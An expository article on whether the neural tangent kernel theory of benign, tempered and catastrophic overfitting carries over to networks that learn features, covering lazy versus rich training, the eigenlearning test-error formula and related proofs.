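# Does the kernel theory of fitting noisy data apply to neural networks that learn features?

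## Kernels, feature learning and fitting noise exactly

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs match a set of labelled examples. Kernel methods, an older family of prediction rules, predict the label of a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. The user chooses the measure of similarity, called the kernel, before looking at any labels. Under certain conditions, a very wide neural network behaves as a kernel method. This matters for the study of overfitting because mathematicians can work out exactly what happens when a kernel method fits noisy data perfectly, but they cannot yet do so for neural networks in general.

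The puzzle behind this interest goes back to an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. The networks fitted these labels even though nothing in the pictures predicted them. An Inception network (a standard image classifier, here with about 1.65 million weights) reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, which is chance for ten classes. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100% on the training images and 85.75% on the test images, without any of the usual measures against overfitting. When only some of the labels were random, the network still fitted all the training labels, and the test error climbed steadily towards 90% as the random share grew.

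If a network can easily memorise random labels, the textbook argument that a model too simple to memorise its data must be fitting a real pattern can't explain why it predicts well. A decade of work has not solved this problem. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from the observation that the learning algorithm generalises well despite lacking a simple model class.

### Error, noise and interpolation

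Suppose there are n training examples, each an input x_i with d coordinates and a label

$$y_i = f^*(x_i) + \varepsilon_i .$$

Here f* is the true relationship between input and label, and ε_i is the label noise, the part of the label that the input does not determine. The noise has mean zero and variance σ². Some noise occurs naturally, as when two annotators disagree about a blurry picture, and experimenters add some on purpose.

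The training error of a predictor f is its average squared error on the n training examples. Its test error is the expected squared error on a new example, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[(y - f(x))^2]$. Label noise gives even f* a test error of σ², and no predictor can do better. This minimum is called the Bayes risk, and a predictor's excess risk is its test error minus the Bayes risk. In classification, the fraction of wrong answers replaces the squared error.

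A predictor interpolates when f(x_i) = y_i for every training example, including noisy ones. At each training input, an interpolator therefore differs from f* by exactly the label noise ε_i. Whether this harms predictions on new inputs depends on how far the error spreads between the training inputs. Statisticians used to assume that it spreads a long way. Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear and Nonlinear Settings*, quotes the older view that interpolating fits are "unlikely to predict future data well at all".

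### Kernel regression in one formula

A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. Let K_n be the n × n table of similarities among the training inputs, k(x) the list of similarities between a new input x and each of them, and y the list of labels. Kernel ridge regression predicts

$$\hat f(x) = k(x)^\top (K_n + \lambda I)^{-1} y .$$

The ridge λ penalizes the size of the solution. When λ is above zero, the predictor is smoother but misses the training labels slightly. Ridgeless regression sets λ to zero and interpolates the labels as long as K_n is invertible. Of the many functions that pass through the n points, it gives the one with the smallest norm, a measure of size defined by the kernel. Gradient descent in very small steps, started from zero, reaches the same function without a penalty, as Bartlett points out for linear regression.

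Kernel regression is also ordinary linear regression on features φ(x), because every kernel is an inner product of features, K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). Choosing a kernel in advance therefore means choosing the features in advance. The features usually differ in strength, and the kernel's eigenvalues measure these differences. In many cases the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−b), and the exponent b matters a good deal for how noise behaves.

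What makes an exact theory possible is that the labels enter the formula only once, and linearly. With λ = 0 the prediction splits into two pieces:

$$\hat f(x) = k(x)^\top K_n^{-1} f^*_n \;+\; k(x)^\top K_n^{-1} \varepsilon ,$$

where f*_n lists the true values at the training inputs and ε lists the noise. One piece would be there without any noise, and the other is pure noise passed through a fixed filter. The size of each follows from the kernel, the inputs, the target and σ².

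### From a network to its tangent kernel

Let f(x; θ) be a neural network with weights θ, and let θ₀ be the random weights it starts from. If training moves the weights only a little, a first-order Taylor expansion is accurate:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is still a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the weights. It is a linear regression in which the features of x are the gradients of the network's output, one feature for each weight, and those gradients depend on the random starting point and on nothing in the labels. A linear regression on features is a kernel method, and here the kernel is

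$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0).$$

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced this kernel, usually called the NTK, in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. Training the linearised network to convergence on squared error is equivalent to ridgeless kernel regression with Θ, fitted to the difference between the labels and the network's initial outputs.

The same kernel turns up without any approximation. When the weights follow the gradient of half the summed squared error in very small steps, the chain rule gives the motion of the output at any input x:

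$$\frac{d}{dt} f(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Theta_t(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

Each training example changes the prediction at x in proportion to its current error and its similarity to x. The similarities, Θ_t, are computed from gradients at the time-t weights, so they can change during training. If Θ_t stays constant, the network is a kernel method. Jacot and colleagues proved that this happens in the limit of infinite width. The kernel of a finite network is random at initialisation, but as the hidden layers widen, it converges to a deterministic kernel that stays constant over any fixed period of training.

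A count of magnitudes shows why. Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

where σ(·) is the activation function (not the noise level). Suppose every neuron's weights shift by a small amount δ in a helpful direction. The m shifts add up, each carries the factor 1/√m, and so the output moves by about √m·δ. To move the output by an amount of order one, which is what fitting the labels takes, a δ of about 1/√m is enough. With a million neurons each one moves by a thousandth. Its response to any input hardly changes, and the kernel, which is an average over all the neurons, changes by a similarly small amount. Jacot and colleagues make the same observation about their proof: the change in any single neuron vanishes with width while the collective change does not.

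*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) gives a condition for the linearisation to hold, without explicit reference to width. The gradients must change little over the distance that the weights travel to fit the labels. The weights generally have to travel further to fit noisy labels than clean ones, because noise has components that the kernel can fit only with large weight changes. The approximation is therefore generally less reliable when a network fits noise exactly.

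The other conditions are also nontrivial. Besides infinite width and weights that stay near their starting values, *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists special scaling factors in the network's construction and an infinitesimal learning rate.

Training is called lazy when the tangent kernel stays almost constant. In the feature-learning regime, which many authors call rich, the hidden representation changes to suit the task, and the kernel changes with it. A kernel computed from such a network's features after training is called a learned kernel.

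### One network, two ways of training

Width is not really what makes training lazy. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any smooth model trains lazily if one multiplies its output by a large enough constant. Their device is to train, in place of f, the function

$$F(x) = s\,\big[f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta_0)\big],$$

with the output scale s as a dial. Subtracting the initial output makes F start at zero, and dividing the loss by s² keeps the training time comparable from one setting to the next. The labels do not change. If s is 1,000, then f has to move by only a thousandth of a label's size, so the weights barely move and the expansion around θ₀ stays accurate. If s is 0.001, f has to move by a thousand times a label's size, and no tiny adjustment of the weights will do that. Chizat and colleagues proved that over a fixed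 training time the weights travel a distance of order 1/s, and that the gap between the network and its linearisation shrinks at the same rate.

They also varied s in VGG-11, a convolutional image classifier. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as s rose from 1 to 10 million, and then reached a plateau. In a wider version, the standard network classified 89.7% of test images correctly and the linearised one 61.7%. The linearised network reached only 61.0% accuracy on its training images, so it was far from interpolating them. The experimenters traced this to numerical problems caused by a badly conditioned kernel. People often cite the gap in test accuracy as evidence that kernels are a poor model of networks. It shows that lazy training can be much worse in practice, but it does not compare two networks that both interpolate.

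In the one-hidden-layer network above, shifting each neuron by δ now moves the output by s√m·δ, so each neuron has to shift by about 1/(s√m). Training is therefore lazy when s√m is large, and features start to move when s falls to about 1/√m. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) found this boundary in deep networks in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*. They trained fully connected networks to sort clothing images into two groups, varying s over eleven orders of magnitude at several widths. When they plotted test error against s√m and rescaled the error axis, the curves for different widths coincided. The better regime depended on the architecture. Fully connected networks generally had lower error with lazy training, while convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 had lower error when they learned features.

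Setting s to 1/√m turns the prefactor 1/√m of the network into 1/m, and that is the mean-field scaling:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

Under the mean-field scaling, each neuron has to move a distance of order one however large the width m is, so the learning rate must grow with m to make up for the smaller gradients. The same network therefore has two infinite-width limits. Under the NTK scaling, 1/√m, the limit is regression with a constant kernel. Under the mean-field scaling, the limit is a density over the neurons' weights, which follows a differential equation much as if the neurons were interacting particles. In this limit the features keep changing, and the model stays nonlinear.

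The choice of scaling can greatly affect test error. Chizat and colleagues trained networks on 100-dimensional inputs to imitate a three-neuron network. As they added neurons, the test error got worse under the 1/√m scaling but stayed close to zero under 1/m.

A cleaner example is the single-index model, a target that depends on the input only through one hidden direction, f*(x) = g(w*·x). Misiakiewicz and Montanari consider inputs spread evenly over a sphere and a function g that is not a polynomial. In this setting, the excess risk of lazy networks and the corresponding kernels stays above some positive constant for any sample size that grows as a fixed power of the input dimension d. A single neuron trained by gradient descent learns such a target from about d log d examples if its activation function is g and g is smooth, bounded and increasing. The neuron needs fewer examples because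 training can rotate its weights toward w*, while the kernel treats all directions alike.

Lazy and rich are the ends of a range. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) still use the output scale to set how much feature learning occurs, but they find several kinds and stages of it that the lazy-rich split groups together.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

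Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify the effect of fitting noise exactly by the limit of the expected test error as the number of training examples n grows. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest achievable value, tempered if it approaches a higher but finite value, and catastrophic if it grows to infinity.

| Overfitting | Limit of test error, regression | Limit of test error, K classes | Everyday interpolator |
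|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | the Bayes risk | the Bayes risk | singular kernel smoothing |
| Tempered | finite, above the Bayes risk | between the Bayes risk and random guessing | piecewise-linear interpolation |
| Catastrophic | infinity | random guessing, 1 − 1/K | polynomial of degree n − 1 |

Kernel smoothing predicts a weighted average of the labels of nearby training points. In the singular version, a training point's weight grows to infinity as the new input approaches it, for instance as an inverse power of the distance. At a training input, that point's own label therefore outweighs all the others, and the predictor interpolates, meaning it fits that label exactly. A short distance away, the weights are comparable again, so the predictor averages many labels and the noise cancels. The result looks like a smooth curve with a thin spike at every noisy point, and the spikes take up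 less room as data accumulate. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, use this picture for benign overfitting generally. They write the predictor as a simple part that predicts plus a spiky part that interpolates, and they conjecture that deep networks also decompose this way.

In one dimension, piecewise-linear interpolation joins neighbouring points by straight lines. The prediction at x is a weighted average of only the two labels on either side of x, so the noise doesn't average out as the data grow. At a fraction t of the way between two neighbours, the noise in the prediction has variance σ²(t² + (1 − t)²), where σ² is the variance of the label noise. Averaged over t, this is two thirds of σ², which is the excess risk that remains with unlimited data if the true function is smooth.

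A polynomial of degree n − 1 can also pass through any n points with distinct inputs, but it has to swing wildly between them to fit the noisy labels, and the swings grow with the degree.

Mallinar and colleagues compare methods by their noise profile, the curve of large-sample test error against the amount of noise added to the training labels. On clean test data, the profile rises as two thirds of the noise variance σ² for a method that joins the training points with straight lines, and stays flat for a benign method. A method can be benign when the input dimension d grows with the number of training points n, and tempered when d is fixed. Mallinar and colleagues hold d fixed, while much of the earlier work on benign overfitting lets it grow with n.

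A model's bias is the error of the average predictor obtained by training it many times, on fresh samples and from fresh initial weights. Its variance is the error that comes from the spread of individual predictors around that average. Noise that a kernel method has fitted appears as variance because it differs from one sample to the next. The interpolation threshold is the model size, or the sample size, at which the model can only just fit the training data exactly, and in simple models the variance peaks there.

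For a kernel chosen in advance, all of these quantities follow from the formula for ridgeless regression, because the filter applied to the noise does not depend on the noise. A network that learns features uses its labels twice, to shape the kernel during training and as the values it fits with that kernel. The filter then depends on the noise, so the split into a clean piece and a noisy piece fails, and the exact theory no longer applies without changes. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, report that there is still no complete theory of overfitting in nonlinear deep networks. The question is therefore which results proved for kernels chosen in advance remain true when the kernel depends on the training labels, including their noise.

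## What kernel theory predicts when a model fits noisy data

Most of the theory's predictions come from one formula for the test error of kernel regression. Several groups derived equivalent versions around 2020, using methods from statistical physics. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) gives the most readable version, which Mallinar and colleagues used to work out which kernels show benign, tempered or catastrophic overfitting.

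### The test-error formula

The formula treats a kernel as a weighted sum over a list of functions,

$$K(x,x') = \sum_i \mu_i\,\psi_i(x)\,\psi_i(x').$$

The functions ψ_i are the kernel's eigenfunctions. Over the data distribution they are uncorrelated, and each has an average square of one. The eigenvalue μ_i is the weight on ψ_i. The eigenvalues run from largest to smallest and have a finite sum. For a kernel on a circle that depends only on the angle between two points, the eigenfunctions are sines and cosines, and the low-frequency ones usually have the largest eigenvalues. The target expands in the same functions as f* = Σ v_i ψ_i, where v_i is the amount of the i-th function, or mode, in the target.

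With n training examples and ridge λ, the expected test error is approximately

$$R_n \approx \mathcal{E}_0\Big(\sum_i (1-L_i)^2 v_i^2 + \sigma^2\Big), \qquad \mathcal{E}_0 = \frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}, \qquad L_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\kappa},$$

where κ is the positive number that solves

$$\sum_i L_i + \frac{\lambda}{\kappa} = n .$$

L_i is the learnability of mode i, which measures, from 0 to 1, how well the regression recovers that mode from n examples. The sum of (1 − L_i)²v_i² is the part of the target that the regression misses. The constant κ acts as a threshold. Modes with eigenvalues far above κ have learnability close to 1, and modes with eigenvalues far below it have learnability close to 0. As n grows, κ shrinks and more modes have eigenvalues above it.

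Without a ridge, the learnabilities of the modes add up to exactly n for any kernel, which Simon and colleagues call a conservation law. A kernel that makes one mode more learnable must therefore make others less learnable.

The factor 𝓔₀ multiplies the noise. Because the learnabilities sum to n, its denominator equals Σ L_i(1 − L_i). Modes that the regression fits completely or ignores add nothing to this sum, while a mode with learnability one half adds a quarter. So 𝓔₀ is close to 1 when the total learnability is spread over many modes that each have little, and large when nearly all of it comes from modes with learnability close to 1. The formula includes the noise on the test label, so the excess risk is R_n − σ².

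### Eigenvalues that follow a power law

Suppose the eigenvalues are μ_i = i^(−b) with b > 1 and there is no ridge. As n grows, κ goes to zero, so the learnability of each mode goes to 1. The missed part of the target then vanishes, provided the target has no weight on modes whose eigenvalue is zero. The remaining test error comes from the noise and tends to σ² times the limit of 𝓔₀.

To find that limit, write the learnability as a function of a continuous index,

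$$L(x) = \frac{x^{-b}}{x^{-b}+\kappa} = \frac{1}{1+\kappa x^{b}},$$

and replace the sums over i by integrals from 0 to infinity. L decreases steadily from 1, so this changes each sum by at most 1, which is negligible next to n. The condition on κ becomes ∫L dx = n. Now integrate by parts. The boundary term xL(x) is zero at both ends because b > 1, and the derivative satisfies −xL′ = bL(1 − L), so

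$$n = \int_0^\infty L\,dx = -\int_0^\infty x L'\,dx = b\int_0^\infty L(1-L)\,dx = b\Big(n - \int_0^\infty L^2\,dx\Big).$$

Rearranging gives ∫L² dx = (1 − 1/b)n. The denominator of 𝓔₀ is therefore n/b, and

$$\mathcal{E}_0 \to b, \qquad R_n \to b\,\sigma^2 .$$

The excess risk tends to (b − 1)σ², which is tempered overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues derived the same limit from two integrals whose cosecant terms cancel, and suspected there was a shorter derivation.

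With b = 2 and n = 1,000, the learnability falls to one half at about the 637th mode, the squared learnabilities sum to 500, and 𝓔₀ is 1,000/500 = 2. Interpolating the noise therefore doubles the test error, and it would still do so with a million examples.

Mallinar and colleagues checked the limit on synthetic data with 10,000 modes, independent Gaussian features and exact power-law eigenvalues. At n = 1,024, the measured test error was close to bσ² for each exponent they tried.

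### Slower decay, a ridge, and faster decay

A positive ridge λ makes the fit benign. The condition on κ implies κ ≥ λ/n. Because the eigenvalues have a finite sum, almost all modes with index comparable to n have eigenvalues below λ/n. The sum of the squared learnabilities therefore becomes a vanishing fraction of n as n grows, so 𝓔₀ tends to 1.

Very slow eigenvalue decay has the same effect without a ridge. If μ_i = 1/(i log^c i) with c > 1, the eigenvalues decay just fast enough for their sum to be finite, and the many tiny eigenvalues in the tail together take up much of the supply. The tail acts like a ridge, but the regression still interpolates the data. Mallinar and colleagues knew of no standard kernel in fixed dimension whose eigenvalues decay this slowly.

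Overfitting is catastrophic when the eigenvalues decay faster than any power of i. If each eigenvalue is a tenth of the one before, the learnabilities drop from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within a few modes around the n-th. The sum of L_i(1 − L_i) then stays at about 0.43 however large n is, and 𝓔₀ is about 2.3n. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/w²) for a width w, is also catastrophic, because its eigenvalues fall roughly like exp(−i^(2/d)) on data that fill d dimensions.

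*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) classifies overfitting by the limit of k/r_k as k grows, where r_k is the sum of all eigenvalues after the k-th, divided by the largest of them. Overfitting is benign if the limit is zero, tempered if it is finite and positive, and catastrophic if it is infinite. If the eigenvalues decay as a power law with exponent b, r_k is about k/(b − 1), so k/r_k tends to b − 1, which is also the excess risk in units of σ².

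These labels describe behaviour in the limit of infinite data, and practical sample sizes can be far from that limit. In high dimension the Gaussian kernel's noise factor grows only like n^(2/d), which is about 1.03 for a million examples in 1,000 dimensions. Consistent with this, Mallinar and colleagues saw no catastrophic overfitting from a Gaussian kernel on a sphere of dimension 1,000 with up to a million samples. In low dimension they saw all three behaviours at ordinary sample sizes when they trained on pure noise: a Gaussian kernel with ridge 0.1 was benign, a Laplace kernel (the same formula with the distance not squared) was tempered, and a Gaussian kernel without a ridge diverged.

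### The ReLU tangent kernel on a sphere

The case that matters most for networks is the tangent kernel of a fully connected network with ReLU activations, max(0, x). For inputs spread over a d-dimensional sphere its eigenvalues decay with exponent b = (d + 1)/d, the same as for the Laplace kernel. Here d is the dimension of the surface itself, so the inputs have d + 1 coordinates. The excess risk is then

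$$(b-1)\,\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{d}.$$

On an ordinary sphere (d = 2), interpolating the noise adds half the noise variance to the test error. The added error falls to 10% of the noise variance at d = 10 and 1% at d = 100. It is above zero in every fixed dimension, but in high dimensions it is small enough to be mistaken for zero.

The constant in this formula may not be exact, because the derivation replaces the kernel's eigenfunctions with independent Gaussian random variables of the same variances. The actual eigenfunctions are deterministic functions of the same input and are not independent. In one dimension the constant can be checked exactly, because the Laplace kernel approaches piecewise-linear interpolation as data accumulate, and the excess risk of that method is two thirds of σ². The formula, with b = 2, gives σ², so it predicts the right kind of overfitting but overestimates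 the excess risk by half. In higher dimensions, Mallinar and colleagues measured an excess risk for the Laplace kernel that shrank in proportion to 1/d, but they could not tell whether the constant in front was 1 or smaller.

A second reservation, from Barzilai and Shamir (2023) in *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions*, is that the tangent kernel's eigenvalues follow their power law only at indices much larger than some power of the input dimension d. With images of several thousand pixels, no real data set may be large enough for the power law's exponent to apply.

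### Effective ranks

Linear regression allows a rigorous version of much of this, without the physics. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, study the smallest-norm solution that interpolates n noisy labels, for inputs whose covariance has eigenvalues μ_1 ≥ μ_2 ≥ … . They assume that the inputs have independent components with light tails, once one rotates and rescales them. Two effective ranks measure how flat the tail of the spectrum is, the r_k above and a second one:

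$$R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\mu_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i^2}.$$

If the tail consists of p equal eigenvalues, both ranks are p. Let k* be the smallest k at which r_k exceeds a constant multiple of n. If k* is small next to n, the noise adds an excess risk that lies, up to constant factors, between upper and lower bounds of the form

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\Big).$$

The k*/n term comes from estimating k* strong directions from n examples, as in ordinary regression. The n/R term comes from spreading the remaining noise across the weak directions, and it is small when there are many more of these than examples. If k* is not small compared with n, the excess risk stays above a constant times σ². For the model to learn the target accurately, the sum of all the eigenvalues divided by the largest must also be small compared with n.

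A power law does not meet this condition. Its r_k grows in proportion to k, so k must be proportional to n for r_k to reach a given multiple of n, and k*/n does not shrink as n grows. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, for a fixed infinite sequence of eigenvalues of the form i^(−b) log^(−c)(i + 1), overfitting is benign only if b = 1 and c > 1. They concluded that benign overfitting is a rare accident when the data lie in a fixed infinite-dimensional space.

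Benign overfitting is much more common when the number of dimensions is finite and grows faster than n. The eigenvalues can then decay exponentially, provided one adds the same small variance in every direction and that variance is not exponentially small. Because these theorems let the dimension grow with n, they do not contradict the tempered result for a fixed dimension. Bartlett and colleagues also warned that their assumption of independent components does not hold for the neural tangent kernel, so their theorem does not apply directly to wide networks.

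### What the proofs establish for real kernels

Later work has narrowed but not closed the gap between the formula and actual kernels. Montanari's lecture *Overparametrized models* (2025) presents the formula as a theorem that Chen Cheng and Montanari proved in 2022. The theorem bounds the relative error of the approximation but requires features that concentrate well, as independent light-tailed ones do. In *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024) proved tempered and catastrophic overfitting under light-tailed features in fixed dimension. They also found that independence between the features is important for keeping the overfitting tempered, so they doubt the Gaussian shortcut.

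Barzilai and Shamir reject the shortcut for common kernels. For a Gaussian kernel with width parameter 3/8 and one-dimensional Gaussian inputs, they show that the third and all higher moments grow without limit down the list of eigenfunctions. Using much weaker assumptions, they prove that the variance of a ridgeless fit with power-law eigenvalues is at most σ²n^(2(b−1)), up to logarithmic factors. For the ReLU tangent kernel on a d-dimensional sphere, the bound grows as n^(2/d), which they call nearly tempered. At d = 10 and a million examples, the bound allows the variance to grow by a factor of about 16, whereas the Gaussian formula predicts a constant.

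The growth may be real in some cases. Barzilai and Shamir took the kernel of a three-layer network in which only the last layer trains, spread the inputs evenly over a disk, and fitted pure noise. The median variance over 100 trials appeared to keep rising with n. The experiment covers only one kernel in two dimensions, but it is a reason not to treat tempered overfitting as proved for every kernel with a power law.

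Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Mind the spikes* that common kernels in fixed dimension cannot overfit benignly. A predictor's excess risk stays above a constant times the noise variance σ² if it meets two conditions. Its training error must be below σ² by a constant fraction, which means it has fitted some of the noise, and its norm must be at most a constant multiple of the minimum-norm interpolator's. Kernel gradient descent meets the norm condition at every stopping time and ridge strength, so the result also covers models that have fitted only part of the noise. The theorems include ReLU tangent kernels of any depth.

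A predictor that fits a constant fraction of the noise is wrong by a constant amount at a constant fraction of the n training points. If it is not too steep, it stays wrong in a region of volume of order 1/n around each of those points. The volumes of these regions add up to a constant.

The way out is to make the predictor steep. Haas and colleagues add a narrow spike to an ordinary kernel,

$$K(x,x') = \tilde K(x,x') + \rho\,S(x,x'),$$

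where S is a Laplace kernel whose width shrinks much faster than the distance between neighbouring training points. Between two different training points S is almost zero, and between a point and itself it is 1, so the table of similarities is close to K̃_n + ρI. At a new input every spike is almost zero. The ridgeless prediction is therefore

$$\hat f(x) \approx \tilde k(x)^\top(\tilde K_n + \rho I)^{-1}y ,$$

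which is ordinary kernel ridge regression with ridge ρ, except that the predictor also jumps to each noisy label at the training points. With suitable choices of ρ and the width, it learns as fast as the best regularized method up to a logarithmic factor, in any fixed dimension.

A wide network can have such a kernel if its activation function includes a small, high-frequency oscillation. Haas and colleagues added a sine wave with an amplitude of about 0.014 and a frequency of 100 to the ReLU, then trained a two-layer network with 20,000 hidden neurons on 15 noisy points on a circle. The network interpolated the points with nearly optimal test error, while the test error of a plain ReLU network got worse as training went on. With only 15 points, the experiment is just a demonstration, and they deliberately kept the network close to the kernel regime. They left open how a network that learns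 features could acquire the same spikes.

When the dimension d grows with n, benign overfitting can occur without a specially designed kernel. Barzilai and Shamir let n grow like d^τ, with τ not a whole number, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere and kernels that depend only on the angle between inputs. The variance then tends to zero, fastest when τ is halfway between two whole numbers, where it is of order σ²/√d, and slowest when τ is near a whole number. The test error can therefore rise and fall repeatedly as data accumulate. However, the regression can learn only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree at most τ.

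### Linearity in the labels

With a fixed kernel the prediction is linear in the labels, and this fact depends on none of the approximations above. If a(x) lists the weight that each training label gets, then

$$\hat f(x) = a(x)\cdot y, \qquad a(x) = (K_n+\lambda I)^{-1}k(x),$$

and no label affects the weights. Stopping gradient descent early changes them but keeps them independent of the labels. Since the noise has mean zero, the expected excess risk splits into a bias, which involves only f*, and a variance,

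$$V = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|a(x)\|^2 ,$$

in which f* does not appear. In the closed-form formula this variance is (𝓔₀ − 1)σ². The factor 𝓔₀ also multiplies the missed part of the target, but that term would be there with clean labels too.

Fitting noise therefore adds the same amount of test error whether the target is a constant or a complicated function. Experimenters can measure this added error once, by training on pure noise, and the result holds for every target. Doubling the noise variance doubles the added error.

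A kernel that training has shaped with the labels has weights a_y(x) that depend on y. Let y₀ be the clean labels, so that y = y₀ + ε. The change in the prediction due to the noise is now

$$a_y(x)\cdot\varepsilon \;+\; \big[a_y(x)-a_{y_0}(x)\big]\cdot y_0 .$$

The a_y(x)·ε part is still noise passing through a filter, but the target has helped shape the filter, which may let through more noise or less. The remaining part, which has no counterpart in kernel theory, is the harm, or conceivably the benefit, of fitting the clean signal with features that the noise has altered. The algebra does not determine the size or sign of either effect. This difficulty disappears if one learns the kernel from one set of labels and then uses it to fit an independent set, because the kernel is fixed for the second set.

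Linearity also depends on which norm the interpolator minimizes. It holds for the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm, which gradient descent finds. Modern optimizers such as Adam can favour other norms, for which the interpolator usually has no closed form. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, proved that benign overfitting in linear regression extends to many of these norms under conditions like those of Bartlett and colleagues. It can fail when the norm is the sum of absolute values. For example, with random-sign inputs, the excess risk can grow at least as fast as σ² log n. So two models with the same fixed features can respond differently to noise solely because they were trained with different optimizers.

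### Five predictions for a trained network

If a trained network behaves like ridgeless regression with a fixed power-law kernel, such as the ReLU tangent kernel, experiments on it should give the following results.

| Prediction | In kernel regression | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant cost at large n | Excess risk levels off near (b − 1)σ² with d fixed | The excess tends to zero, or keeps growing |
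| Cost proportional to the noise | Doubling σ² doubles the added error | The added error grows faster or slower than σ² |
| Cost falls with dimension | About σ²/d on a d-dimensional sphere | No change with d, or a rise |
| Ridge or early stopping is a cure | Excess risk tends to zero as n grows | A gap remains under the best ridge or stopping time |
| Harm does not depend on the target | Same added error for simple and complex targets | The added error changes with the target |

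Even with a ridge penalty, the variance can fall slowly as the sample size n grows. For power-law eigenvalues and d = 10, Barzilai and Shamir's 2023 bound on the variance falls only like n^(−1/11) if the ridge λ stays constant, and like n^(−6/11) if λ grows like √n. Training for time t on the average squared error is roughly equivalent to using a ridge of n/t, so training has to stop well before the network interpolates the data.

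The predictions also differ in how much we could conclude if a network violated them. The predictions that the error added by noise is proportional to the noise and doesn't depend on the target follow from linearity alone. Under squared error, they hold exactly for every kernel chosen in advance, at any sample size, so a network that violates either is not doing fixed-kernel regression. The predictions that the added error is constant and that it falls with dimension depend on the shape of the spectrum and partly on the Gaussian approximation, so a network could violate them because n is too small or the approximation is poor. In classification, even a fixed kernel's error rate need not rise in proportion to the share of wrong labels, because turning a numerical output into a class is not a linear step.

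## The case that the kernel picture carries over

Researchers who think that the theory of fixed kernels carries over to networks defend one of two claims. The strong claim is that a network's tangent kernel at initialisation explains what happens when the network interpolates noisy labels. If so, all five predictions in the table above should hold for a wide enough network, with that kernel's eigenvalues in the formulas. The weak claim is that a trained network is still a kernel method, but with a kernel it learned during training, and that the formulas hold with the learned kernel's eigenvalues. Under the weak claim, noise may harm the network's predictions more or less than the initial kernel's, because a learned kernel can have a different exponent b.

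### Kernel machines that interpolate

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, argued that neural networks are not the only models that can fit noisy data and still predict well. They trained kernel machines on six real and two synthetic data sets until the machines had no classification error, or almost no squared error, on the training data. The machines still predicted well on test data, even with many corrupted training labels. The Laplace kernel fitted random labels easily, as ReLU networks do, while the Gaussian kernel needed many more passes through the data. Once both had overfitted, their test errors were similar. Belkin and colleagues took this as a sign that the kernel function, more than the training procedure, determines how well an interpolating solution predicts.

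Belkin and colleagues also proved that a smooth kernel can fit noisy labels only with a solution whose norm grows nearly exponentially with the number of examples. The generalisation bounds then in use grew with the norm, so they gave no useful guarantee for these solutions. The researchers reasoned that theorists who could not explain why an interpolating kernel machine predicts well were unlikely to explain it for a deep network.

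This shows a resemblance, but two systems can behave alike for different reasons. The similarity between the two kernels is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the formulas in the previous section class the Gaussian kernel as catastrophic and the Laplace kernel as tempered, yet in high dimension the difference is too small to see at ordinary sample sizes. Establishing the strong version requires showing that a network stays lazy while it fits the noise.

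### Proofs for lazily trained networks

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Deep Neural Networks under Lazy Training*, studied ReLU networks of any depth L that sort inputs into two classes. The points of each class scatter around a centre, with independent coordinates and thin tails, and the two centres are mirror images of each other. Noise flips each label with probability p, which is below one half. The main assumption concerns the tangent kernel: two inputs from the same class must be more similar, on average, than two inputs from different classes, by some gap Δ. After n steps of stochastic gradient descent, each on one example, the network satisfies

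$$\text{test error} \;\le\; p + \exp\!\left[-c\left(\frac{n\,\alpha\,(1-2p)\,\Delta}{\Lambda}\right)^{2}\right],$$

where α is the step size, Λ is the steepest slope of the trained network and c is a constant that depends on the data. Test labels are noisy too, so p is the Bayes risk. The factor 1 − 2p appears because a correct label pushes the output the right way and a flipped label pushes it back.

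The bound depends on the dimension d through the gap Δ. In an example with inputs on a sphere, Zhu and colleagues calculated that Δ is of order 1/√d, so more dimensions require more data, but n need not be smaller than d. For this bound, the width has to exceed only about L² times logarithmic factors. Driving the training loss close to zero requires a much larger width, polynomial in n, L and the inverse of the smallest distance between inputs with different labels.

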